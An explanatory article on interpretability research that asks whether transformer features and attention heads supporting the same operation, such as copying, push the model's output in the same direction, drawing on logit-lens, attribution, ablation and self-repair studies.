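# Whether features with the same function in a transformer push its output in the same direction

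## Features, output directions and the question

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs internally. Much of the work on language models concerns features. A feature is a direction in a model's activations, which are the vectors of numbers the model computes as it processes text. Each feature is active on only some inputs. Researchers often describe a feature by the words it makes more likely. For example, one feature might raise the chance of "s" after an apostrophe, and another might raise the chance of a closing bracket.

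Such a description assumes that the feature pushes the model's output the same way every time it is active. That seems reasonable for the apostrophe feature, but it is less obvious for a feature that supports an operation, such as copying a word from earlier in the text. The word to copy may be "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so a feature that helps with both would seem to need to promote a different word each time. Several features may also support copying, and they may or may not push the output in the same direction. If they don't, a list of promoted words is a poor guide to what these features do.

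### From the residual stream to the logits

A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector at each token position. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds something back. In the notation used here, which simplifies that of McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, the update at layer ℓ is

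h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attn(ℓ) + mlp(ℓ)

The term attn(ℓ) is the output of the attention heads, the units that move information from one token position to another. The term mlp(ℓ) is the output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each position separately. After the last layer, L, the model normalizes the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix U, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary:

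y = U N(h(L)), where N(h) = g ⊙ h / σ(h)

The entries of y are the logits, one score per vocabulary token, and softmax turns them into probabilities. The normalization N is RMSNorm, where σ(h) is the root mean square of the entries of h, g is a learned vector that rescales each entry, and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. GPT-2 and some other models use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the entries.

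The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. McGrath and colleagues subtract the average logit before measuring, which removes such uniform shifts.

### What a sparse autoencoder feature adds

Single entries of the residual stream are hard to interpret, because each tends to respond in several unrelated contexts. A common explanation is that the model represents more features than it has dimensions and packs them in as overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that tries to unpack them. It rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

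z = φ(E h + b)

ĥ = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

The encoder, with weights E and b, computes an activation zᵢ for every feature i, and the function φ leaves most of these at zero. The decoder rebuilds the original vector from the nonzero activations and a constant offset c. The vector dᵢ is feature i's decoder direction. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained such networks on small models from the Pythia family. They minimized the squared reconstruction error ‖h − ĥ‖² plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the activations, which trained the SAE to rebuild each vector accurately from few features.

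*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) describes a feature's encoder weights as reading from the residual stream to determine whether the feature activates, and its decoder direction as writing to the stream when it does. An active feature i always adds zᵢdᵢ to the stream, where zᵢ is its activation and dᵢ is its decoder direction. The activation changes the length of this vector but not its direction. This fixed direction in the residual stream does not guarantee a fixed effect on the model's output.

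The expectation sometimes holds. Cunningham and colleagues found a feature that activates on apostrophes. When they removed it, the logit for "s", the token that follows the apostrophe in "let's" or in a possessive, fell most. One short label covers both the feature's trigger and its effect on the output. But the target token hardly varies here, so we can't infer from this case what happens when it does.

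### The logit lens and direct logit attribution

The logit lens is the usual shortcut for reading an intermediate vector. It applies the model's final normalization and unembedding matrix to that vector, as if the remaining layers did not exist:

lens(h(ℓ)) = U N(h(ℓ))

The result is a set of logits, and the highest ones show which tokens the activation would favour if the model stopped at layer ℓ. The same operation works on a single decoder direction:

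lens(dᵢ) = U N(dᵢ)

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives both formulas and takes the twenty highest-scoring tokens as the readout of a feature. The second formula doesn't use a prompt, so it produces one list per feature, regardless of what the feature does in a particular text.

Normalizing dᵢ by itself poses a small problem, and Liu and Deng list it among the choices a reader might reasonably question. In an actual run, the model divides by the size of the whole residual stream, not that of one feature's direction. With RMSNorm, the substitution multiplies every score by the same positive number, so the ranking of tokens stays the same, but the scores are not logit changes in any real prompt.

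Direct logit attribution (DLA) repairs this by working inside a particular prompt. The final residual stream is a sum of everything that earlier parts of the model wrote, so the logit of a token t splits into one term per part. If u is the row of U that belongs to t, then

logit of t = sum over parts p of u · (g ⊙ p) / σ(h(L))

where p runs over the initial token embedding, the output of every attention head and the output of every MLP. For an SAE feature the corresponding term is

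DLA of feature i on t = zᵢ u · (g ⊙ dᵢ) / σ(h(L))

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats direct logit attribution (DLA) as a generalization of the logit lens to any vector of a suitable size, including sparse autoencoder (SAE) decoder weights. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes it as the logit lens applied to individual components. Some work, such as *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), omits the normalization, which simplifies the formula and leaves out the scale.

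The split is exact when the normalization is kept, and Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, used it to check their measurements. Their prompts list short sentences, each followed by an arbitrary label such as "foo" or "bar", and the model has to label a new sentence. They split the margin, which is the logit of the correct label minus that of the other. In Qwen3-4B, a model with 36 layers, the summed contributions matched the model's actual margin with a mean error of 0.045 nats. (One nat, a unit of log-probability, multiplies the odds by about 2.7.) On prompts with twelve examples, the margin was 0.68 nats. The attention heads in the last six layers contributed 0.66 nats, those in layers 21 to 29 contributed 0.14, and the late MLPs reduced the margin by 0.11.

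Direct logit attribution (DLA) can mislead about where an answer comes from, even though its contributions sum exactly to the logits. The heads in layers 21 to 29 include the ones that find the right label in the prompt and copy it to the last position. They write little of the answer into the logits directly, because heads in the final layers read the copied information and pass it on, so DLA attributes the answer mainly to those final heads.

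### Direct and total effects

What DLA measures is the direct effect of a feature: the change in the logits when its write goes straight to the unembedding matrix and every later layer's output stays as it was. The total effect is the change when the later layers are free to respond. For a feature that is active in a given prompt, the total effect of its presence is

Δᵢ = y(model as it runs) − y(model with zᵢ set to 0)

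Setting zᵢ to zero in this way is an ablation, and the difference between its total and direct effects comes from later layers responding to the missing write. McGrath and colleagues show that unembedding a component's output, with the scale σ held at its original value, gives the direct effect of removing that component. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* points out that unembedding cannot recover the effect through later layers, and measuring that effect requires intervening on the running model.

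A feature's top logit-lens tokens can be very different from what it makes the model write. Arad and colleagues describe a feature in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model whose top logit-lens tokens are all variants of "primary". When they steered with this feature, adding its direction to the activations at high strength while the model wrote, the model produced "school school school" rather than "primary", as though the previous word had been "primary". The logit lens recovered the word the feature stands for, which later layers used as an input.

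Gao and Gao measured the split between the routes. They copied the outputs of twenty label-reading heads in Qwen3-4B from one prompt into a matched prompt that favoured the other label, which moved the margin by 1.08 nats. They then froze the inputs of later components at their original values. Freezing late attention left 0.81 nats of the shift, and freezing the late MLPs as well left 0.39, so roughly a third of these heads' effect on the margin went directly to the logits. In Llama-3.2-3B the same freezing did not reduce the shift, so the balance between routes has to be measured for each model.

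Ablating a component can do less damage than its direct effect predicts, even though ablation also removes whatever later layers would have built on the component's output. McGrath and colleagues found this in most layers of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, using 1,209 factual prompts. When they removed one attention layer, later attention layers often increased their own contribution, and late MLPs that had been lowering the answer's logit lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) likewise found that total effect tracked direct effect "only somewhat" for the 45 heads and MLPs with the highest direct effect on multiple-choice answers in a Chinchilla model. Both results concern heads and layers, and McGrath and colleagues left open whether features show the same self-repair. Still,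 the results are a good reason to measure the two effects separately. Newer tools try to account for both direct and indirect effects. *Query Lens*, for example, extends the logit lens for SAE features to effects that pass through later parts of the model.

### How a fixed write can have a changing effect

Ablating feature i removes the vector zᵢdᵢ from the residual stream at one layer. The direction dᵢ is the same in every prompt, but the effect of removing the vector also depends on later attention, MLPs and normalization, and so on the rest of the prompt. For this reason, *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) measures effects at the output.

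Attention is probably the most important route for an operation like copying. A head compares a query vector at the current position with key vectors at earlier positions, and retrieves information from the positions that match. Liu and Deng note that a feature's write can shift either the queries or the keys in the next layer, and that a feature can have a precise role in directing attention without aligning with any recognisable token. Suppose a feature makes the last position attend to whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. If the word that followed was "apple", the head retrieves information about "apple", and if it was "car", information about "car". The same write therefore leads to different logit changes in the two prompts.

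A feature's effect on an MLP's output depends on the rest of the prompt because MLPs are nonlinear. For example, suppose a neuron outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise, and a feature adds 1 to that input. If the rest of the prompt contributes 3, the feature raises the neuron's output from 3 to 4. If the rest contributes −2, the neuron outputs zero with or without the feature. Each layer has thousands of neurons, and the set that a feature can influence differs from one prompt to the next.

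The final normalization has a weaker influence of the same kind, even for a feature in the last layer. For a small write d, the normalized vector changes by approximately

g ⊙ (d − (h·d / ‖h‖²) h) / σ(h)

where h is the final residual stream. Dividing by σ(h) alters only the size of the effect. The subtracted term alters its direction as well, because it points along h, which is different in every prompt. The term vanishes when d is perpendicular to h, and DLA leaves it out by holding σ fixed.

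Steering experiments show part of this in practice. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that the size of a fixed steering vector's effect varies substantially across test examples, for all seven prompt types used to produce the vectors. The direction of the effect could still be constant. Nothing in the architecture forces it to change much, since later layers could respond in nearly the same way on every input. How similar their responses are has to be measured for each feature.

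### Consistency and agreement

Dividing a logit change by its length removes its overall strength and leaves its output direction, the pattern of raised and lowered tokens. The usual way to compare two output directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they are the same, 0 when perpendicular and −1 when opposite.

A claim that copying features "push the same way" can refer to consistency or agreement. A feature is consistent if its output direction stays the same when the prompt changes so that the target token (the correct next token) is different. Two different features that both support copying agree if their output directions match.

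Whether a feature pushes the output in the same direction in every prompt is a separate question from whether two features push it in the same direction as each other. One copying feature could push toward the same tokens in every prompt while a second consistently pushes toward different ones. Two features could also agree completely within each prompt even though their directions change between prompts, for example if both raise "apple" when the answer is "apple" and "car" when the answer is "car". Comparing one feature's effect in the "apple" prompt with the other's in the "car" prompt would miss this agreement, so a test of agreement has to specify which prompts it uses.

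With the normalization scale held fixed, an SAE feature's direct effect is always a positive multiple of U(g ⊙ dᵢ). Its direction therefore cannot change from prompt to prompt, so finding it constant is no evidence about the model, and only the total effect can show whether the feature is consistent. Either effect can be used to test whether different features agree, since two decoder directions may or may not be similar. For an attention head, even the direct effect can change direction with the target, because what the head writes depends on the position it attends to.

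Hoang and colleagues ablated the same feature in many prompts to test whether its effect was consistent, and found that few features push the output in a single reusable direction. They borrow a distinction from programming, between values and pointers, to explain what one might expect. A value-like feature relates to stored information, such as the fact that Paris is in France, which is the same wherever the feature is active. A pointer-like feature is repeatedly active in tasks such as copying, where the operation stays the same but the prompt supplies the answer. Their method compares a single feature's effects across prompts, so testing whether different features with the same role push in the same direction requires other evidence.

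### Three ways a model could implement a role

A feature's functional role is the operation it supports, as distinct from the content it represents. A model could carry out an operation such as copying in at least three ways, and the expected output directions depend on which one it uses.

A role might be one fixed vector, so that every feature with the role writes roughly the same direction into the residual stream, whatever the prompt. Research on function vectors suggests this. When researchers take a vector from a model's activations on worked examples of a task and add it elsewhere, the model performs the task. If the vector acts directly on the logits, it has to promote the same tokens each time, which suits a role like "end the sentence" better than copying. But if it works by making later layers perform the task, the features can all promote the same word in any given prompt, even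 though that word changes from prompt to prompt.

A role might instead be a map, a rule that turns whatever the prompt supplies into an output. Gao and Gao's label-reading heads fit this description because they copy the label they find at the matching position. If "foo" and "bar" are swapped throughout the prompt, the correct answer flips, and the heads promote the new answer. The relation between the label they read and the label they promote stays the same across prompts. An SAE feature's direct effect cannot be such a map, because the feature writes in only one direction. The feature could still be part of a map by steering a later head, in which case its total effect should change with the target.

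The role might also be spread over many token-specific features, one for "the next word is apple", another for "the next word is car", with some earlier mechanism choosing which to activate. Each feature would have a consistent effect, which the logit lens would read correctly. But the features would push the output in different directions, and examining any one of them would not show that they belong to the same operation. Features with such narrow effects exist. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) reports that ablating a single-token feature lowers that token's logit in six language models and three families of SAE. Depending on the layer, the ablation acts through later computation or affects the output directly. The paper also found that a feature for a given token can be necessary in one SAE family and locally redundant in another. Some of the apparent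 spreading may therefore come from the choice of SAE, since a different one trained on the same model could divide the operation differently.

A real model can mix all of these. For example, fixed vectors could start a map that ends by activating token-specific features, and the answer would then depend on which layer one examines.

### Copying "apple" and copying "car"

A toy example with invented numbers shows what a cosine between two output effects can and cannot tell us. Suppose that copying "apple" raises the logit of "apple" by 1, and copying "car" raises the logit of "car" by 1. Suppose also that both push the logits by an amount a in some shared direction, perpendicular to the "apple" and "car" axes. Written along those three axes, the effects are

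copying "apple": (1, 0, a)

copying "car": (0, 1, a)

The dot product of the two is a², and each has length √(a² + 1), so the cosine between them is a²/(a² + 1).

| Shared push, a | Cosine between the effects | Change in "apple" minus "car" when copying "apple" | Same, when copying "car" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | +1 | −1 |

With no shared push, the effects are perpendicular. At a = 2 their cosine is high, but the part that determines the choice between "apple" and "car" is unchanged. A high cosine therefore shows that the effects have a lot in common, but not whether they favour the same word.

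Even a small shared effect on many tokens can produce a high cosine. Suppose two copying features each raise the logit of a different token by 1. If both also slightly favour nouns in general, raising the same 400 other tokens by 0.1 each, the shared part of the push has length 2 and the cosine could reach 0.8. That effect would be real and common to both features, but hardly anyone would describe it as copying. A uniform shift is more misleading because it doesn't change any probabilities. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, if both features instead add 0.01 to every logit, the cosine is about 0.83. Subtracting the average logit change from each push first brings the cosine back to almost exactly zero.

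A cosine of 0.8 between two effects could describe the consistency of one feature across two prompts or the agreement between two features with the same role, because the arithmetic is the same. Averages need similar care. The average effect over n such words keeps the shared push at its full size a but shrinks each word's own push to 1/n. With a = 1 and 100 words, the shared part has length 1 and each word's part has length 0.01. This can affect any method that summarises effects over many contexts, including the Jacobian lens, which *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) describes as using a corpus to estimate a map that transforms an activation before decoding.

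## Copying in attention heads and attention features

An attention head can copy thousands of different words with a single set of weights, because those weights map each token the head reads to the token it promotes. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on attention outputs splits this operation into many features, each of which promotes a different word.

### From the token read to the token promoted

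The query and key matrices of a head set the attention weight αⱼ that the current position gives to each position j. These weights are positive and sum to 1. The value and output matrices set what the head writes for each position it attends to. Their product is a single matrix, W_OV, and the head's write is

head output = α₁ W_OV x₁ + α₂ W_OV x₂ + α₃ W_OV x₃ + …

where xⱼ is the normalized residual stream at position j. Suppose for now that xⱼ is just the embedding of the token there, which is the vector the model starts from. If W_E is the matrix with one such embedding per column, then placing W_OV between it and the unembedding matrix gives a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary:

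M = U W_OV W_E

The entry in row t and column s is how much full attention to token s adds to the logit of token t, up to the scale of the final normalization. In a copying head, the large entries are on the diagonal, so attending to "apple" raises the logit of "apple".

For example, suppose the diagonal entries of the table M for "apple" and "car" are both 5 and the entries linking the two words are 0. In one prompt the head gives 0.8 of its attention to "apple" and 0.2 to "car", which raises their logits by 4 and 1. In another prompt the attention is swapped, so the logits rise by 1 and 4. Although M is the same in both prompts, the cosine between (4, 1) and (1, 4) is about 0.47. It would be 0 if the head had attended only to "apple" in the first prompt and only to "car" in the second.

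No real head has a perfect diagonal. Each head in GPT-2 small compresses the information it moves into 64 numbers, while the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so its outputs for different tokens have to overlap. Its outputs for two words of the same kind, such as two first names, probably overlap more than its outputs for a name and a verb.

A copying head must also find the right word to copy. If "chalk board" appears early in a text and "chalk" appears again later, an induction head attends to "board" and promotes it. It can do this because an earlier head, called a previous-token head, has written at the position of "board" that the previous token was "chalk". *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares the copying circuits for tokens of different frequencies. Common and rare words seem to share one copying mechanism, because the core of the circuit is largely the same in every frequency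 band. That core contains a disproportionate number of previous-token heads.

### Name movers in GPT-2 small

The best-known copying heads come from a study of GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how the model does indirect object identification, the task of completing prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. The model gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated name on 99.3% of 100,000 prompts, and the average difference across all prompts was 3.56.

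To find the heads that write the answer, Wang and colleagues ran each prompt again with one head's output replaced by its output on a similar sentence with three unrelated names. The change could affect the logits directly or through later MLPs, but not through other attention heads. Replacing heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the first number is the layer) caused the largest drops in the logit difference. The researchers called these heads name movers. On average, they gave 0.59 of their attention to the correct name.

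Attending to a name does not prove that a head copies it. The researchers therefore compared each head's attention to a name with the size of its write along that name's row of the unembedding matrix. The correlation was above 0.81. They also tested W_OV by itself, with a measure they called the copy score:

1. Take the residual stream at a name token, after the first MLP layer.
2. Multiply it by the head's W_OV, as if the head attended to that token alone.
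3. Apply the final normalization and the unembedding matrix.
4. Check whether the same name is among the five highest logits.

All three name movers scored above 95% on 1,000 samples, while an average head scored below 20%. The score measures how a head's output relates to its input across many names, regardless of where the head attends in any one prompt. It covers only names, so a high score doesn't show that the head also copies digits or verbs.

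Direct logit attribution (DLA) suits these heads because the researcher chooses the token for each prompt. The calculation multiplies the head's output by the unembedding row for the correct name, which is "Mary" in the "Mary" prompt and might be "Tom" in another. Averaging the results over prompts measures how strongly the head promotes the correct name. It does not identify words that the head promotes everywhere, and a head can score highly even if its top token is different in every prompt.

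Averaging the head's output vectors before unembedding them would instead leave mostly the part common to all names. Wang and colleagues relied on this when they ablated heads by substituting an average output, which removes the identity of the name but can preserve the fact that the head is outputting a name. A name mover may therefore always push toward names in general while also pushing toward a particular name that changes with the input, like the shared and word-specific parts in the apple and car example.

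Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the logit of the name they attend to. When the researchers reversed the sign of W_OV, these negative name movers had a copy score of 98%, compared with 12% for an average head. Their output changes with the name as a name mover's does, but in the same prompt the two kinds of head push the model's output in opposite directions, so knowing that a head handles the attended name is not enough to predict even the sign of its effect.

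### Choosing which name to copy

Four heads in layers 7 and 8 help the name movers find the right name. Wang and colleagues called them S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, the repeated name. These heads change the name movers' queries so that the name movers attend less to the repeated name. They send two signals, one carrying the name itself and one carrying only its position, like a pointer. The position signal has the greater effect.

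Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, found features that carry this position signal. They trained an SAE on the output of each attention layer in GPT-2 small, set the layer 5 features to zero one at a time, and recorded the change in the logit difference between the two names. Zeroing any one of three features caused a notable drop, and all three appear to activate on a repeated name depending on whether its first mention came before or after the word "and".

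To check this, the researchers replaced the outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the repeated name with outputs from altered prompts. One set of prompts had new names, extra text at the start and extra text between the two mentions, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". With these, the model retained 93% of the logit difference, measured against a baseline with those outputs set to zero. When the altered prompts only changed "and" to "alongside", the model retained 43%.

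Each of these features writes in a fixed direction to the residual stream, but they support different answers in different prompts. On average, removing them lowers the correct name's logit relative to the repeated name's, although the correct name differs between prompts. A logit-lens list cannot show this. The experiment measured only the difference between these two logits, so the rest of each feature's effect on the output could still have a similar direction across prompts.

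### A feature for each copied word

Most of the copying features that Kissane and colleagues examined are easier to interpret. They studied one in detail, in the last layer of the two-layer model GELU-2L. It activates when a token that came just before "board" earlier in the text appears again, such as "black" in a text that already contains "blackboard". They describe it as "'board' is next by induction". This SAE reconstructs the heads' outputs before the attention layer's output matrix, W_O, acts on them, so the feature's direct effect on the logits is U W_O dᵢ. The feature increases the logit of "board" the most.

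They then tested this reading by ablating the feature wherever it was active over 10 million tokens and measuring how much worse the model's predictions became. Cases where "board" was the correct next token accounted for 82% of the damage. Most of the effect went directly to the logits rather than through the one MLP that follows. When they cut only the direct route, "board" accounted for 84% of the damage, compared with 55% when they cut only the route through the MLP.

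Attention head 1.6, an induction head, explains 94% of the variation in the feature's activation. Most of the head's contribution to the feature comes from earlier "board" tokens, and the share is over 99.9% for activations above 5. Predicting "board" is not enough to activate the feature. It stays off when a sentence about fingernails on a "chalk" leads the model to predict "board", but turns on if "chalkboard" appears earlier in the same sentence.

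Its activations match the description less closely. The researchers wrote a proxy, a simple rule that marks every place where induction would predict "board" next. In a million tokens, the feature was inactive at 68 of the marked places. They read all 68 and judged that "board" was clearly the wrong prediction, often because the text contained a stronger match for another word. Across the same amount of text, the correlation between the feature's activation and the proxy was only 0.50. The proxy is either on or off while the activation varies in strength, which limits the correlation. The feature also activates weakly in many places that the proxy does not mark. Some of these places are near-matches that the proxy misses, but others may be unrelated to "board".

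"Board" is one of hundreds of such features. The researchers took the 586 features whose decoder weights come mostly from head 1.6. For each one, they found the top direct token and checked whether the feature activates before later occurrences of that token but not before the first. Of the 586, 450 passed this test in more than 60% of cases, compared with only 3 of 500 features with little weight from head 1.6. When the researchers ablated the head, 443 of the 450 turned off.

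Head 1.6 applies one map to all its inputs, but the SAE represents the results as a family of features that promote different words. Each feature's direction is presumably close to what W_OV writes for its word. This matches the token-specific implementation described earlier, in which features share a role but each has its own direction. Their shared role is visible in when they activate, not in their top tokens.

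This result may be neat partly because GELU-2L has only one MLP after these features, which leaves little room for later computation to change their effect. The SAE's size also matters. With about 16,000 features for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it cannot give every token its own induction feature, and it may represent some copied words as combinations of others.

Heads that copy the same word can also differ in when they copy it. In GPT-2 small, Kissane and colleagues found that induction head 5.5 responds to a match of a single token, while head 5.1 mostly needs a match of two or more. When they broke the longer matches in real text, head 5.1's average attention to the word that induction would copy fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43. Two such heads could therefore both copy a word in one prompt, while only one of them does in the next. They also estimated that at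 least 90% of the model's heads have several unrelated roles, only one of which is described by a copy score. For instance, head 10.2 copies digits in some contexts and completes web addresses in others.

### Changing the name at the source

If a head copies, changing the word it reads should change the word it promotes. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) tested this on Pythia models early in training, when they usually rank the wrong name higher in indirect object identification. After 2,000 steps, the 160-million-parameter model ranked the correct name higher only 31.7% of the time.

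The researchers first looked for heads that made this error worse. They selected heads by intervening on one set of prompts, then replaced those heads' outputs with average outputs from prompts in which no name repeats. This increased the preference for the correct name in all four models they tested. But the heads might favour the repeated name for some reason other than copying. To test for copying, the researchers took prompts with the same name at both subject positions and replaced only the value vectors these heads read at the first position with those from a prompt that had a different name there. The rest of the model then ran as usual.

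| Model | Heads changed | Original name's logit | Substituted name's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 21 | −2.03 | +2.26 |
| Pythia 160M, trained separately | 12 | −0.48 | +0.55 |
| Pythia 410M | 17 | −0.73 | +0.75 |
| Pythia 1B | 22 | −0.36 | +0.42 |

In every model, the original name's logit fell and the substituted name's logit rose by a similar amount. Later layers' outputs could also change after the swap, so this is evidence about the total effect as well as the heads' direct writes. The swap shifted the output toward the substituted name without changing the heads' weights.

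Dahiya and Blondin also used decoding to look for copying. In each model, they checked whether the five heads that most strongly promoted the repeated name attended to that name and mapped it to its own token. Four of the five did in the 160M model, and all five did in the 410M and 1B models. The researchers treat this only as supporting evidence, because a head's output can decode as copying even if the decoded direction doesn't drive the behaviour.

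They illustrate the gap with a different direction, which distinguishes repeated names from new ones in the residual stream at the second mention. If that direction caused the error, subtracting it should have raised accuracy, but accuracy fell from 31.7% to 23.0% as they subtracted up to four times the direction. This result concerns information about repetition, not the output of the copying heads, but it shows how easily one can mistake a readable direction for a cause.

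Later in training, replacing the copying heads' outputs no longer consistently helped, and a different head had begun to lower the repeated name's score. In the fully trained 160M model, this head gives 93% of its attention to the second mention of the name, up from less than 1% at step 2,000.

### Answers that are not in the attended token

In larger models, the token a head attends to need not be the token it promotes. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, give the example of a question whose answer is "Yuki", where the useful head attends to "Eiffel Tower". Older methods for finding retrieval heads reward a match between the attended token and the generated one, so they would miss this head. The new method, called LOCOS, scores what the head writes. For each source position j it computes

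φⱼ = αⱼ u · (W_O vⱼ)

where vⱼ is the head's value vector at that position, W_O is the head's output matrix and u is the unembedding row of the correct answer. This is DLA split by source position, without the final normalization. The method adds up φⱼ over the passage that contains the answer and subtracts the contribution from an equal length of other text.

This head's output depends on its source in a less simple way than a name mover's does. The vector at "Eiffel Tower" reflects the surrounding sentence as well as the phrase itself, and earlier layers may already have added information about Yuki. The head can therefore write "Yuki" in this text and someone else's name in another, even if it attends to "Eiffel Tower" in both. A copy score based on single tokens would not detect this.

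Ablation supports the method in most of the models tested. In Qwen3-8B, removing the 50 highest-scoring heads lowered the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones from 0.401 to 0, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the 50 heads chosen by the best token-matching method lowered it to 0.292, and removing random heads had little effect. Removing the top 50 heads by a simpler score, which makes the same comparison using only attention, lowered it to 0.148. In Gemma-3-27B, however, removing 20 or more heads did more damage when they were chosen by the attention-only score.

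Literal and non-literal retrieval share some heads. In five of the six models, removing the high-scoring heads also damaged retrieval of answers that appear word for word in the text, though less severely. Simple arithmetic and recall of facts from training stayed near their usual levels. These heads seem to support retrieval from the prompt in general, and what they promote depends on the passage.

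*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) describes two copying routes that run in parallel. Token-level induction heads match and copy exact tokens, while concept-level heads attend to the end of a multi-token word and copy the whole word as a concept, which is useful for translation and paraphrase. Either route can help the model refer to the right thing, but only the token-level route necessarily makes the exact tokens in the prompt more likely.

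He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, found a similar separation in Qwen3-8B. They prompted the model to repeat a name from a sentence, but allowed only a window of 8 to 12 consecutive layers to read the name. No window in the first half of the 36 layers produced a correct answer. Two groups of later layers did, one around layer 20 and one near the end, with a weaker region around layer 24 between them. Blocking access to the name in either group also caused more failures than blocking it elsewhere.

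Next, the researchers stopped the surrounding words from attending to the name, while the answer position could still attend to everything. Almost half the time, the model gave another name for the same person, such as "George" for "Orwell". On two of the five prompt templates, it often failed to identify the person at all, because the answer position now paid less attention to the name. Restoring the surrounding words' access to the name in just layers 5 and 6 substantially improved exact copying on both templates. So late layers extract the name, but early layers help determine whether the late layers copy its exact tokens. A feature involved in that early step could strongly affect copying without directly promoting any part of the name.

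### When other heads compensate

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, although they had expected the model to fail. Other heads had taken over. The eight with the largest direct effect after the removal are called backup name movers. Four of them closely resemble name movers, while the rest behave differently in the intact model, for example by attending equally to both names. DLA on the intact model does not show that these heads will copy the correct name when the name movers are removed.

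Removing heads one at a time does not reliably identify backup heads, which take over when the name movers are removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the 141 heads in GPT-2 small other than the name movers by the effect of removing each one from the intact model. A backup head ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup only 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. Ranking the heads by how much their effects grew after the name movers were removed raised the figure to 94%.

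*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) defines self-repair for a single head as

self-repair = change in the correct logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head contributes 2 directly to the correct logit. Removing that contribution changes the head's direct effect by −2. If the logit falls by only 0.5, self-repair is −0.5 − (−2) = 1.5. The paper found self-repair across ordinary training text, not just in specially built tasks. But the repair was incomplete and noisy, so one can't calculate total effects from direct effects by assuming that other components restore a fixed share.

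*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. As backup heads contributed more, heads that suppress copied tokens contributed less, and by the tenth removal their suppression had almost disappeared. These suppressing heads lower the scores of words that earlier heads have promoted, so they have less to suppress when the promotion stops.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such opposition explains self-repair more generally. On this view, no component needs to detect that another is missing. Some components oppose its signal all the time, and the ablation removes the thing they oppose. The researchers varied a signal in small steps instead of deleting it, and modelled the contribution of a later component r as

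contribution of r = own + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the upstream signal, own is what r contributes without that signal, and γ is fixed. A negative γ means r opposes the signal.

In four models judging statements as true or false, 68 of 81 later components had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those 68 slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the results at strengths in between. In GPT-2 small's name circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach fitted the pattern, all with negative slopes. Some self-repair may work differently, because the other three heads did not fit the pattern and the straight line holds only within the range of signals that occurs naturally.

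If Ahmad and colleagues are right, DLA can overstate a head's importance even without ablation. In the example above, the head writes 2 toward the answer and later components that respond to it write 1.5 against the answer, so the head's net contribution is only 0.5. DLA measures the 2 correctly but attributes the opposing 1.5 to the later components.

### When later layers change what a head wrote

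DLA multiplies a head's output by the unembedding matrix regardless of the head's layer. Early and middle layers may not represent a word along that word's direction in the unembedding matrix, and later layers may convert one direction to the other. A tuned lens is meant to correct for this by learning a matrix A_ℓ and an offset for each layer ℓ, so that unembedding the transformed residual stream approximates the model's actual output. For a head output o, the score changes from u · o to u · (A_ℓ o).

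Gema and colleagues applied this correction in Gemma-3-27B. The highest-scoring heads were still mostly between layers 35 and 60, which suggests that their high scores under plain DLA were not simply due to being near the output. Two heads in layer 11 scored highly only after the correction. But the correction did not improve the ranking overall, since removing just a few heads still did more damage when they were chosen by plain DLA. The correction uses a learned matrix, which can account for the average translation between layers but not for an MLP that responds differently in each prompt.

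*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) studied models that write the wrong plus or minus sign in mathematical work. Some late heads in a Gemma model acted only through the MLPs that follow. Their DLA for the sign was zero, yet removing them on one kind of problem changed how strongly the model preferred that sign.

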